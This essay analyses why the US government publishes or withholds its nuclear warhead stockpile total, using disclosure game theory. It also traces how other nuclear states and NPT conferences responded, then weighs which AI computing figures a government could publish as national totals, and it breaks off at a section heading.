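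Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavorable. This follows because the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so if he thought too well of the product in some cases, he would have to think too badly of it in others. Since he never thinks too badly of it, he can't think too well of it either, and he always learns as much from the salesman's report as he would from full disclosure.

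The same reasoning applies to warheads. Suppose five countries have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 warheads. Everyone knows these five totals but not which country has which. Each country wants to look as lightly armed as possible, perhaps to impress the parties to the NPT. Each may publish its true total or say nothing.

| How the audience reads silence | Who gains by publishing | Who is still silent |
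|---|---|---|
| 3,000, the average of all five | The countries with 1,000 and 2,000 | Those with 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 |
| 4,000, the average of the remaining three | The country with 3,000 | Those with 4,000 and 5,000 |
| 4,500, the average of the remaining two | The country with 4,000 | The one with 5,000 |
| 5,000 | Nobody | The one with 5,000 |

At the start, the audience guesses that a silent country has 3,000 warheads, so a country with 1,000 publishes to show that it has fewer. The country with 3,000 has no reason to publish until the two smaller ones have done so. The audience then raises its guess for the remaining silent countries to 4,000, and the country with 3,000 publishes too. In the end only the country with 5,000 is silent, and the audience can infer its total from that. No treaty or inspector forces anyone to publish, but the audience must have some way to catch a lie.

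### Why real governments stay silent

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them have never published a total, mainly because the audience cannot check it. In the example, if countries could lie without being caught, the country with 5,000 warheads would claim to have 1,000, and so would all the others. The audience would learn nothing from the announcements, and a country with 1,000 warheads would gain nothing by telling the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theories into those in which people can withhold information but not lie, and those in which they can lie without consequence. The American total fits neither group well, because the government could lie about it, but probably not easily or for long.

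Publishing can also have drawbacks, even for a truthful state. Suppose each of the five countries dislikes publishing as much as being thought to have 600 extra warheads. The countries with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 still publish, because each avoids an overestimate of at least 1,000. The country with 4,000 would avoid an overestimate of only 500, so it keeps quiet, and the audience cannot tell it from the country with 5,000. In Washington, the drawbacks include having to get two departments to agree and having to explain any increase.

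Good outside estimates can make this worse. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is burdensome, better outside information can leave an audience worse off, because those who know the truth disclose less. FAS's estimates may have this effect, since an official who thinks everyone already knows the number to within a few percent has less reason to go to the trouble of releasing it.

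The example also assumed that every country wants to look lightly armed, but a country that wants to deter an attack may prefer to look strong. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how Britain resisted inspections between the world wars. In the early 1930s the Admiralty warned that stocks of some war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only because other countries did not know. The government feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection from Germany.

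If all five countries wanted to look strong, the order in the table would reverse. The countries with 5,000 and 4,000 would publish first, and in the end silence would reveal the country with 1,000. So an audience can't interpret a country's silence without knowing what that country wants.

Suppose the audience does not know whether a country wants to look weak or strong. At each arsenal size, half of the countries want to look weak and half want to look strong. The audience first assumes that a silent country has 3,000 warheads. Countries that want to look weak then stay silent if they have 4,000 or 5,000 warheads, and countries that want to look strong stay silent if they have 1,000 or 2,000. The silent countries have an average of 3,000 warheads, so the audience has no reason to revise its guess, and the process in the table stops after the first step.

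US diplomats at an NPT conference may want the stockpile to look small, while US military planners may want Russia and China to see a force that could survive an attack and strike back. Steven Aftergood has argued that a credible total serves both purposes. It can, if the true number is low enough to satisfy the conference and high enough to deter Russia and China. But if the government publishes no total, an outsider cannot tell which audience it had in mind.

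Extreme skepticism can also lead to a disastrous mistake. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. Saddam had reason to fear what inspectors would learn about his security, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing inspectors is more provocative than declining to publish a number, but in both cases outsiders have to guess the motive.

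### How much openness rivals need

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq and Britain to explain why two states may be unable to agree on limits. Each must be open enough that the other would probably detect cheating, but not so open that the other would gain a serious military advantage from what it learned. If detecting cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, the two cannot reach an agreement.

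Some weapons don't pose this problem. In the 1920s the naval powers could limit large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see the ships being built in open yards over several years. Better procedures can also help. While negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. The two sides settled on more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile coming out was of a banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

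A published total avoids most of the danger but provides little assurance. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as one way a state can open itself to monitoring, and warn that such reports may allow "unintended inferences about undisclosed information". That happened when the later figure for retired warheads made it possible to work out the one for 2009. But a Russian official who suspected that the United States had 500 undeclared warheads would learn nothing from another American declaration. To find out, Russia would need access to storage sites, which hold many other secrets.

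But Russia may not need that much certainty. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred weapons requires less intrusive monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban would change the balance of power more. By the same logic, 100 hidden warheads would matter much less in an arsenal of 3,748 than in one of 200. A rough check on the American total could be enough for many purposes, including judging whether the United States has begun a large build-up.

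### What backs up the American figure

Large-scale lying about the stockpile would be difficult because Congress pays to build and maintain warheads, so they appear in budgets and production plans. Officials also make statements to Congress that outsiders can later compare with the total. For example, a Pentagon official told Congress that the new B61-12 bomb would allow the military to cut the number of gravity bombs in the stockpile by nearly half. In 2016 Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, of the Navy's Strategic Systems Program, said that the stock of W76 submarine warheads would fall by nearly half once work on a rebuilt version ended in 2019. When the government published its figures in 2021, FAS noted that the submarine warhead cut was "not yet visible in the stockpile data", unless the Navy had retired the surplus gradually. If officials had been inventing totals to match their statements,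 they could easily have included the cut.

The government has also published other figures that reflected poorly on it, including increases of 20 warheads in fiscal year 2019 and 55 in fiscal year 2022, and the dismantlement of only 69 warheads in fiscal year 2023. Unfavorable figures are usually easier to believe than flattering ones, although the Biden administration could blame the 2019 increase on its predecessor.

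The series makes lying harder too. Anyone who falsified one year's stockpile would have to carry the error into later years and keep the stockpile, dismantlement and retirement figures consistent with one another. Officials of both parties have also used the series. The Trump administration released the total of 3,822 for September 2017, and the Biden administration's July 2024 fact sheet repeats it. Each administration would have had a political motive to expose a false total left by the other.

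The figures are not always consistent, though, as with the unexplained count of retired warheads in the latest fact sheet. Outsiders can find such a discrepancy but cannot make anyone resolve it.

Several sources may be more informative than one. Trager describes Battaglini's result that an audience can sometimes learn everything from more than one informed speaker when a question has several dimensions, but never when it has only one dimension. The government, Congress and FAS have different interests and talk about production, retirement and deployment as well as the total. But these sources are not fully independent, because FAS bases its estimates partly on official figures and its researchers cannot visit the storage sites.

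FAS's estimates would probably expose an absurd official figure, but not every false one. In 2007, outsiders for a time missed a cut of several thousand warheads. An increase of that size would be harder to hide, because the United States would have to build thousands of warheads or return them from retirement. An increase of 50 might go unnoticed.

Finally, the United States would run a risk by lying in either direction. If it understated the total and someone found out, its diplomats would lose credibility at NPT meetings. If no one found out, the low figure might weaken deterrence. If it overstated the total, it would invite criticism for failing to disarm and might encourage rivals to build more. These risks don't verify the total, but they give a rival reason to trust it more than a claim that carries no risk, and probably to treat it as accurate to within a few hundred warheads.

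### Choosing what to publish, and when

The government's freedom to stop publishing is a more serious weakness than its ability to lie. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) describes unilateral disclosures as "discretionary, reversible, and often not verifiable", and contrasts them with treaty measures, which are binding and often verifiable but cover only what states are willing to negotiate. A government that can choose each year whether to publish can mislead people without lying, by publishing only when the total looks good.

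The timing of the releases gives some grounds for suspicion. Four of the eight coincided with meetings where the United States wanted credit for disarming: the NPT meetings of 2010, 2014 and 2015, and a session of the UN's disarmament committee in October 2021, three months before an NPT review conference was due.

A better test is whether the government published reductions sooner than increases. Each total for 2009 to 2023 came out either within 13 months of the count or more than 18 months after it.

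| Publication | September totals | Change from the previous year, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Within 13 months | 2009, 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2023 | −160, −77, −87, −146, −553, −196, −55, −20 |
| After more than 18 months | 2010, 2011, 2012, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 | −47, −169, −16, −37, +20, −37, +55 |

All eight totals that the United States published promptly were lower than the previous year's. It published both increases late, in releases whose newest figure showed a decrease. The median change was a fall of about 117 warheads for the prompt totals and 37 for the late ones.

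Officials who preferred to publish good news would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. If the government had chosen at random which seven of the fifteen totals to delay, both increases would have been among them one time in five. The stockpile also shrank faster under Obama, who published more regularly, than it has since. The Biden administration refused to release the September 2023 total in February 2024, then published it unchanged in July.

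The review conference of August 2022 does not fit the pattern, because Antony Blinken held back a total of 3,713 warheads that would have helped the American case. Officials may already have expected the next total to be higher, and announcing 3,713 in August would have made a later figure of 3,768 look worse. The stockpile grew by 55 warheads in the fiscal year that ended that September, so much of the increase may have happened by the time he spoke. This explanation is a guess, because no official is known to have given it.

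A government can also make its total look better by choosing what to compare it with. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman will report the most favorable ones. The July 2024 fact sheet compares the stockpile with its 1967 peak, a fall of 88 percent, and with its size in the year the Berlin Wall fell, a fall of 83 percent. Measured from 2009, the year of the first total Obama announced, the fall is 27 percent. FAS objected to the same choice of comparison in 2021, pointing out that most of the reduction had happened under the two Presidents Bush. However, the fact sheet also includes the full table of yearly totals, so readers can choose a different starting point.

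### What the silence of 2019 and 2020 hid

The Trump administration's refusals to disclose the stockpile are a useful test because the government has since published the missing totals. In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists doubted that the Pentagon was hiding a build-up, and estimated that the stockpile was at or just below 3,800 warheads. He expected the refusal to "fuel suspicion and worst-case mindsets in adversarial countries". After the second refusal, the Federation warned that secrecy would help people spread false rumors of an increase.

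The stockpile fell from 3,822 warheads in September 2017 to 3,750 in September 2020, a drop of about 2 percent. There was no secret build-up, although the stockpile grew slightly in one of those years. Kristensen's estimate was within about 15 warheads of the total the Pentagon had withheld.

A reader who applied Milgrom's extreme skepticism would have done much worse. The United States had about 2,670 retired warheads in September 2017, judging by official figures for retirement and dismantlement. At worst, such a reader might have assumed that it would return them all to the stockpile, for a total of about 6,500, which would have been more than 2,700 too high in 2020. Even someone who assumed only that the government was hiding an increase would have been wrong, because the total it refused to release in November 2020 was lower than any it had published for the years since 1962.

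The theory can explain this result if the administration wanted to look strong, and the Washington Times's report that it was protecting deterrence suggests that it did. A falling total would then have been bad news worth hiding. But a fall of 2 percent would hardly have weakened deterrence, and the same administration had published a larger fall in 2018. In 2019 Kristensen also offered what may be the simplest explanation, which is that officials who disliked disclosure stopped it because they could, and nobody in the White House objected.

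One case is enough to show that silence does not always mean a build-up, but not how often it does. This case is also not a hard test, because the total changed so little that the government had almost nothing to hide. It does not show whether secrecy did any harm either, because that would depend on what Russian and Chinese officials believed at the time, which neither government has disclosed.

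The United States has kept both large increases and large cuts in its stockpile secret. The stockpile grew from 22,229 warheads in 1961 to 31,255 in 1967. Between 2003 and 2007 it fell from 10,027 to 5,709, and the government still would not publish the numbers, though they would have helped its case at the 2005 review conference. Secrecy was the normal policy in both periods, so outsiders would have learned very little from a new refusal. Stopping after several years of publication is more noticeable, but even then the government may have changed its policy on secrecy without changing its plans for the arsenal.

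The government has not published totals for September 2024, 2025 and 2026, but outsiders have little reason to infer much from that alone. Of the seven totals it published late after 2009, five were lower than the previous year's, and the largest increase was 55 warheads. That record would be a poor guide if the United States has since decided to expand its arsenal. Production plans and budget requests to Congress would be better evidence of such a decision than a missing total.

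## Whether other nuclear-armed states followed

When the Department of Defense released the total in May 2010, a department official called it a model "we hope that others will follow". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NPT*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thought the release put pressure on other nuclear powers and called on Russia to publish comparable information.

None of the eight other nuclear-armed states publishes an exact count of its warheads. Britain came closest to following the American example, publishing an upper limit on its stockpile three weeks after the US release. France had announced an upper limit two years before the release, and stopped publishing figures in March 2026. Russia and China have never published a total. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates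 that all nine states together had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026. The latest official American figure is 3,748, so the other eight probably have about 6,000 between them.

### Britain

Before 2010, Britain published only the number of warheads available for use on its submarines, according to The Irish Times' *UK to limit nuclear stockpile*. On May 26, 2010, Foreign Secretary William Hague told Parliament that the total stockpile would not exceed 225 warheads, with up to 160 operationally available. The UK government's *UK Minister attends Review Conference following UK disclosure of nuclear stockpile* explains that the 160 figure was already public and that the government had already acknowledged keeping some extra warheads for maintenance and logistics, so the announcement added only the maximum number of extras.

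Hague's figure was a maximum, but the Foreign Office then confirmed that Britain had 225 warheads at the time, according to Ceasefire.ca's *Two hundred and twenty-five*. Kristensen wrote in *Britain Discloses Size of Nuclear Stockpile* that he and Robert Norris had estimated 25 fewer. Their estimate was 11 percent too low, whereas their latest estimate of the American stockpile was off by only 13 warheads.

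Kristensen also pointed out that the United States had published its whole stockpile history, while Britain had published only the current size of its own. Britain later said it would reduce the ceiling to 180 by the mid-2020s, but it published no yearly totals, so outsiders could not tell whether the cuts were happening. FAS's *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* calculated that steady cuts would have brought the stockpile to just below 200 by 2021, but concluded that it had probably never fallen below 225.

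In March 2021 the UK government abandoned the planned reduction and raised the ceiling to 260. Its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* also announced that Britain would no longer "give public figures for our operational stockpile, deployed warhead or deployed missile ...". *Going Ballistic*, from the London defense institute RUSI, lists the limits Britain had previously published: 120 operational warheads, and no more than 40 warheads and 8 missiles on each submarine.

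The UK government said that some states were significantly increasing and diversifying their arsenals, and that new technologies and doctrines made its old plan impossible. In its *Note on Nuclear Weapon Announcements in the United Kingdom’s Integrated Review* (2021), Pugwash interpreted the decisions as reflecting a belief that Russia in particular had become a grave threat.

Sources measure the increase in the ceiling from different baselines. FCDO (2021), a post on the British foreign ministry's blog, put it at about 15 percent, measuring from 225. British Pugwash's *Summary of Meeting, 24 March* put it at more than 40 percent, measuring from the planned 180. The foreign ministry also stressed that 260 was "a ceiling, not a target, and it is not our actual stockpile". The new ceiling therefore revealed less than the old one had in 2010, when the ministry confirmed that Britain had exactly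 225 warheads.

British officials still present their country as open. In 2024 the ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament called transparency a priority and cited the published ceiling. The UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, published on February 26, 2026, covers what Britain did to carry out the NPT from 2022 to 2026. It follows a format that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states adopted in 2013. In it, the government says it hopes the coming conference will agree on ways to strengthen transparency and accountability.

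### France

President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300 warheads, and his successors François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron repeated it, according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, says France reduced its arsenal to fewer than 300 warheads in 2008, half its Cold War maximum. Outside analysts estimate that France now has about 290.

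On March 2, 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base, Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of France's nuclear warheads, the first since 1992. He also said that "we will no longer communicate figures regarding our nuclear arsenal" (translated in European Pravda's *Macron*, 2026). He did not say how large the increase would be, according to Berry's *Macron says France to increase its nuclear arsenal* (2026).

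In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) gave several reasons for the increase, including better missile defenses, the rise of regional powers and the possibility that France's adversaries might act together. His only stated reason for the secrecy was to cut short any speculation. This is an odd reason, because people usually speculate more about a number when a government withholds it. CSIS suggests that secrecy helps France because uncertainty makes an adversary's calculations harder, and because without a fixed ceiling France can adjust the arsenal to whatever it needs to get through enemy defenses.

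The ministry's brochure says France is still committed to "adequate" transparency, meaning openness about doctrine, organization, capabilities and modernization programs. It also calls on other nuclear-armed states to do more. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the defense minister, Catherine Vautrin, denied that France was entering an arms race, on the grounds that it does not size its arsenal by comparison with other countries. Outsiders will find this claim harder to judge without a figure. An increase to 320 warheads or to 500 would fit everything France has announced, but the two would look very different to Russia.

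### Russia

At the 2010 review conference, Russia handed out a brochure with a chart of what it called the "actual quantity of nuclear weapons". In *Russian Nuclear Weapons Account Falls Short*, Kristensen found that the chart used numbers from the expired START treaty, which assigned a set number of warheads to each missile or bomber regardless of how many it carried. These numbers also included some weapons that were no longer operational and left out strategic warheads in storage. The brochure listed 3,900 strategic warheads, while Kristensen estimated that Russia had deployed about 2,600. Russia could have claimed a deeper cut by publishing the real number.

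The brochure said only that Russia had 25 percent as many shorter-range weapons as in 1991, and gave no number for either year. The United States also publishes only a percentage for its shorter-range weapons, but its stockpile total includes them.

That same month, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, Andrei Nesterenko, praised the American release. He said that once New START took effect, Russia could consider disclosing its "total number of deployed strategic delivery systems and the warheads attributed to them", the Deccan Herald reported. This fell well short of a stockpile total. The first New START figures, from June 2011, included 1,537 Russian warheads, about an eighth of the 12,000 that Kristensen and Norris had estimated for the whole Russian arsenal a year earlier. The American release did not cause that disclosure, because the two presidents had signed New START almost a month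 before the release.

Russian officials do not appear to have explained in public, as directly as China has, why they withhold the rest. A likely reason is Russia's large number of shorter-range weapons. Anyone could subtract the New START count from a Russian total to get an upper limit on them. Washington wanted to include these weapons in the next negotiations, so publishing a total would have given it a useful number before the talks began.

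### China

China has described the size of its arsenal only by comparison. In April 2004, its foreign ministry said that China "possesses the smallest nuclear arsenal" of the recognized nuclear-weapon states. Arms Control Wonk's *How Many Chinese Nuclear Weapons Redux 3* (2005) took this to mean fewer than 200 warheads, since most people believed that Britain had about 200. But Britain had not published its total either, so outsiders had to guess that total to interpret China's claim. In 2007, the British defense minister, Des Browne, said that Britain had the smallest stockpile. Both statements could have been true when made if China's arsenal outgrew Britain's in between.

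Chinese writers quickly saw the American release as a demand that China disclose its own total. Teng (2010), in *Transparency Conceals Fear*, wrote that many analysts thought Washington was trying to pressure China and others to follow. A commentary translated by Watching America, *Should China Follow America's Example?* (2010), called Washington's hope "wishful thinking" and questioned whether the American number was true.

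Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, gave the official reason for China's secrecy in an interview reported by the South China Morning Post. Fu said China's nuclear strategy needed "a certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers" to work, which is the usual argument for secrecy about a small arsenal. He said this ambiguity was especially necessary when a hostile United States had 6,000 warheads, roughly the American stockpile and retired warheads combined.

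The argument has become weaker as the arsenal has grown. Kristensen and Norris estimated about 240 Chinese warheads in 2010. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600, more than Britain and France are thought to have together. China's public description has hardly changed. In October 2023, when reporters asked about a Pentagon projection of more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, a foreign ministry spokesperson objected to the report but did not deny the numbers, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). She said China had always kept its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", a description a government could give of 240, 600 or 1,000 warheads.

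China also says that the United States should act first. *China implies US hypocrisy over nuclear disarmament*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, quotes another Chinese spokesperson as saying that Washington should "substantially reduce its nuclear arsenal" so that other nuclear-weapon states could join the disarmament process. The spokesperson did not say how large the cuts would have to be. On this view, an American total mainly shows how much Washington still has to cut, and publishing it does not oblige Beijing to do anything.

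### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

In May 2010 Kristensen wrote that declarations from India and Pakistan would be welcome. He expected less from North Korea and noted that Israel had not acknowledged having nuclear weapons. None of the four is known to have published a total since.

On August 19, 2026, President Trump said that North Korea had 57 warheads. Phillips (2026), in *Trump reveals exact number of North Korea's nuclear weapons*, reported that no US official had publicly given an exact number before. Because the disclosure came from another state, it does not show that North Korea has become more open. If the figure came from American intelligence, North Korea could compare it with the true number and learn how well the United States can count its warheads. In 2010 the Defense official had declined to give an estimate for Russia, saying he did not know of an unclassified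 one. When Trump spoke, the newest official total for the US stockpile was almost three years old.

### How much the American example explains

The order of events rules out some explanations. The table sets British and French decisions beside American ones.

| Date | United States | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Keeps its total secret | France announces fewer than 300 warheads |
| May 2010 | Publishes 5,113 | Britain announces a ceiling of 225 |
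| April 2019 and November 2020 | Refuses to release new totals | No change |
| March 2021 | Newest public total is for September 2017 | Britain raises its ceiling and withdraws its operational figures |
| October 2021 | Publishes again | No change |
| August 2022 to February 2024 | Withholds new totals | No change |
| July 2024 | Publishes again | No change |
| March 2026 | Newest public total is for September 2023 | France announces an increase and stops publishing figures |

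France disclosed the size of its arsenal in 2008, before the United States did, so it cannot have been copying the American disclosure. Britain may have been following the American example when it disclosed its own total in 2010. Kristensen wrote that Britain had followed the French and American examples. *British last-minute contribution to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*, from the British think tank BASIC, agreed and expressed hope that Russia and China would be next.

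British ministers gave other reasons. Hague said that openness would build trust between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and noted that the new coalition government had promised a strong British role at the review conference, which was to end two days later. The conference could have led Britain to publish even if the United States had not. Britain's disclosure was also closer to the French one, since it gave a ceiling but no past totals. The American release probably made it harder for the new government to offer nothing at the conference in New York, but it was only part of the reason for a fairly small step.

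Both reversals came after US refusals to disclose the stockpile total. Britain began disclosing less four months after the refusal of November 2020, much as Kristensen had warned it might. It stopped publishing its number of deployed warheads but kept a public ceiling on its stockpile, whereas the United States was then withholding its stockpile total while publishing its number of deployed warheads under New START.

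France provides even weaker evidence of American influence. It kept its public ceiling for nearly seven years after the United States refused to disclose its total in April 2019, while American publication resumed, stopped and resumed again. Macron's speech mentioned American policy several times, including the shift in American priorities and the end of New START a few weeks earlier. He called the rules of arms control "a field of ruins", but did not mention the missing American totals.

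Britain and France each announced that they would publish less at the same time as they announced that they might have, or would have, more warheads. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the French decision as part of a wider trend of growing arsenals and sharper competition between major powers. Both governments disclosed the direction of the change but withheld its size, which a yearly total would have shown.

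Other states' secrecy may still have had some influence. BASIC thought Britain wanted to give its planners "the kind of wiggle room enjoyed by other possessor states". Those states could include the United States, but Russia and China had had that flexibility for much longer.

### The total as a diplomatic argument

American diplomats could use the total to criticize Russia and China even if it didn't persuade them to publish their own. They often did so when the American figures were out of date. According to Larson (2021), the US disarmament ambassador, Robert Wood, complained in July 2021 that China did not divulge details of its arsenal. The newest American total was then nearly four years old.

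The G7 leaders' praise for American, French and British openness in May 2023 had a similar weakness. The United States had just refused to release a newer total, and Britain had withdrawn its operational numbers two years earlier. Only France was still publishing as much as before, and it stopped less than three years later.

In April 2025 the second Trump administration took credit for figures that its predecessor had published. Paul Watzlavick, who led the US delegation at a preparatory meeting for the next review conference, called the United States "remarkably transparent" for releasing its stockpile numbers twice in four years, but did not mention the refusals of 2023 and 2024. He contrasted US transparency with China's "opaque" build-up. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) also quotes his complaint that American openness had "not been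 met with reciprocity by China and Russia".

In his opening statement to the 2026 review conference on April 29, Yeaw said the United States had made proposals to the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states on transparency, reducing risks and nuclear testing. He did not say whether the proposals included exchanging stockpile totals. He also wanted the conference to support discussions in which all five states would answer questions about their national reports, and said that Russia and China had shown "some willingness to engage".

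China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, sounded much less willing that day. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Sun described the American proposal for talks as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said that China "has no interest" in such attempts. Kristensen's estimates had already put Russia's arsenal ahead of the American one in 2010, but Russia has published no total that would show which is larger. On May 21 the United States, Britain and France called for talks among the five to promote "mutual transparency", less than three months after France had stopped publishing its own figures.

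### The review conferences

If the American total was meant to help NPT conferences succeed, its record since 2010 is poor.

| Conference | Newest American total | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | September 2009, released on opening day | Agreement | None that prevented it |
| 2015 | September 2014, announced at the conference | No agreement | US objection to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
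| 2022 | September 2020 | No agreement | Russian objection to wording on an occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | September 2023 | No agreement | US–Iranian dispute over wording on Iran |

The 2010 conference was the only one of the four to agree on a final document. The stockpile release may have helped, but the Obama administration had also just signed New START, and nobody can separate the effects. In 2015 the United States announced a new total and the number of retired warheads, but that year's conference ended without a final document because the United States blocked agreement.

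A newer total would probably not have saved the conferences of 2022 or 2026, because their main disputes were about Ukraine and Iran. In 2026 many states without nuclear weapons also complained that the final draft did not commit the nuclear powers to resume arms control negotiations. The United States faced this criticism even though it had published a stockpile total. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific commitments from the text.

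The 2010 agreement led to a more modest kind of openness. It called on the five to agree on a standard form for reporting what they had done under the treaty, and all five submitted national reports in 2014. Hartwell and Spilman note that these differed so much in structure and detail that readers could hardly compare them. The standard form has not produced comparable warhead totals from all five. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was still asking for the number, type and status of each state's warheads.

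Efforts to make the five answer questions about their reports have also stalled. In 2023 a working group considered such recommendations, but China, Russia and Iran rejected them. The final draft of the 2026 document would have scheduled these discussions for the next review conference, but that provision lapsed with the rest of the text. The conference is due in 2031, and its first preparatory meeting in 2028.

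## Which AI figures a government could publish as national totals

The American nuclear stockpile total is useful to the public because it counts something definite, changes slowly, and leaves out the most sensitive details. Outsiders can also roughly check it, and the officials who publish it know the true number. These five qualities have little to do with nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to publish a national total for artificial intelligence (AI) would need a figure that shares them, or would have to accept a less useful one.

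### Five tests from the warhead case

A total needs a defined unit. The stockpile total has one, since it covers active and inactive warheads but not retired ones.

A national total also has to change slowly enough to still be roughly accurate when it is published. From 2017 to 2023 the US nuclear stockpile changed by less than 2 percent a year, so a total that is a year or two old still describes it fairly well.

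The total should not reveal dangerous details; the warhead count, for example, leaves out types, locations and readiness. Outsiders also need some way to check the total, as they can check the warhead count against FAS's estimates and the budgets that Congress passes. Finally, the government has to know the figure. The Energy and Defense Departments look after every American warhead, so they already had the number when they argued about whether to release it.

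The table applies these tests to the main candidates. The verdicts are judgments, and the reasons follow.

| Candidate | Defined unit | Slow change | Detail stays hidden | Outside check | Government knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of defense and intelligence agencies | Possible | Unlikely | Yes | Weak | Could find out |
| National AI chips or data-center power | Possible | No, but buildings take time | Yes, if there are many owners | Fairly good | In part |
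| Largest training run | Mostly | No | No | Poor | Only if companies report it |
| AI systems in government use | No | Uncertain | Yes | Some | Mostly |
| Scores on capability tests | Only within one test | No | Mostly | Good for released models | For the models it tests |

### Computing capacity in defense and intelligence agencies

Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips, so computing capacity roughly limits what an organization can do with AI. Of the candidate figures, total computing capacity is the most like the stockpile in that the government could calculate it from its own equipment lists and contracts.

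A government would first have to choose a unit. Chips differ in speed, and a simple count would treat old and new ones alike. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies convert the hours their different chips run into equivalent hours on one standard chip, such as Nvidia's H100. The same method would work for a government agency. Suppose an agency owns 10,000 H100s and rents another 5,000 for half the year. It has either 10,000 or 15,000 chips on any given day, and can use about 110 million chip-hours over the year. If it reported only its capacity on September 30, it could make that figure a third smaller by ending the rental the day before. A yearly total of hours would be harder to manipulate.

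A government that only wants to publish a total would do better to count all the computing power AI companies use than only the part that goes into making AI more capable, even though rivals care most about that part. The narrower figure has no standard definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose one for companies but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They also point out that counting all of a company's work would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition because they want to restrict computing power while leaving companies free to use some of it for safety, a reason that doesn't apply to publishing a total.

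The Pentagon already volunteers a different figure, the number of people who have used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. In July 2026 it reported almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That figure doesn't show how much computing power the platform runs on or what people use it for.

Outsiders would struggle to check a total for the agencies' computing capacity. They cannot see inside classified facilities, and a rented chip in a commercial data center looks the same whoever is using it. But a combined total would protect the agencies' secrets well, because it would not show how much capacity goes to the military or the intelligence services, or how much is used for training new models or running existing ones.

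### National chips and data-center power

A count of all the AI chips in a country would be easier to check. The research group Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models, data centers and chip owners, and outsiders could compare the government's total with its estimates, as they do with FAS's estimates for warheads. Large data centers need big buildings, cooling equipment and connections to the power grid, so they are about as easy to notice as the warships that naval powers limited in the 1920s without inspections.

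Electrical power is a simpler unit than H100 equivalents because a megawatt is the same in every country, whereas someone has to decide how many H100s a newer chip is worth. But newer chips do more work with the same power, so two countries with equal megawatts could have very different computing capacity. Officials would also have to decide how to count a data center that runs AI on some of its machines and stores photographs on others.

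Smuggled chips would be hard to include in a national total. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, a plausible price for an advanced chip, that would be 100,000 chips. The Chinese government may not know where they all are, and including them in a published total would mean admitting to the smuggling. An American total based on legal exports would also miss them. But outsiders found the discrepancy in ordinary trade statistics, which they couldn't do for warheads stored in a bunker.

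A national total also needs a rule for whose chips to count. If a company in one country rents a data center in another, both governments could count the capacity, or both could leave it out. This is only a slight problem for warheads, since the United States counts the bombs it keeps in Europe as its own.

A national total also reveals more about each owner when there are few owners. If two companies own all of a country's 10 million AI chips, the one with 6 million can subtract its own chips from the total and learn that its competitor has 4 million. With 20 owners of similar size, each would learn only how many chips the other 19 have combined. A few large companies dominate advanced AI, so a chip total could reveal more about each of them than the stockpile total does about any type of warhead. Officials could limit this by rounding the total or including smaller owners.

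### The largest training run

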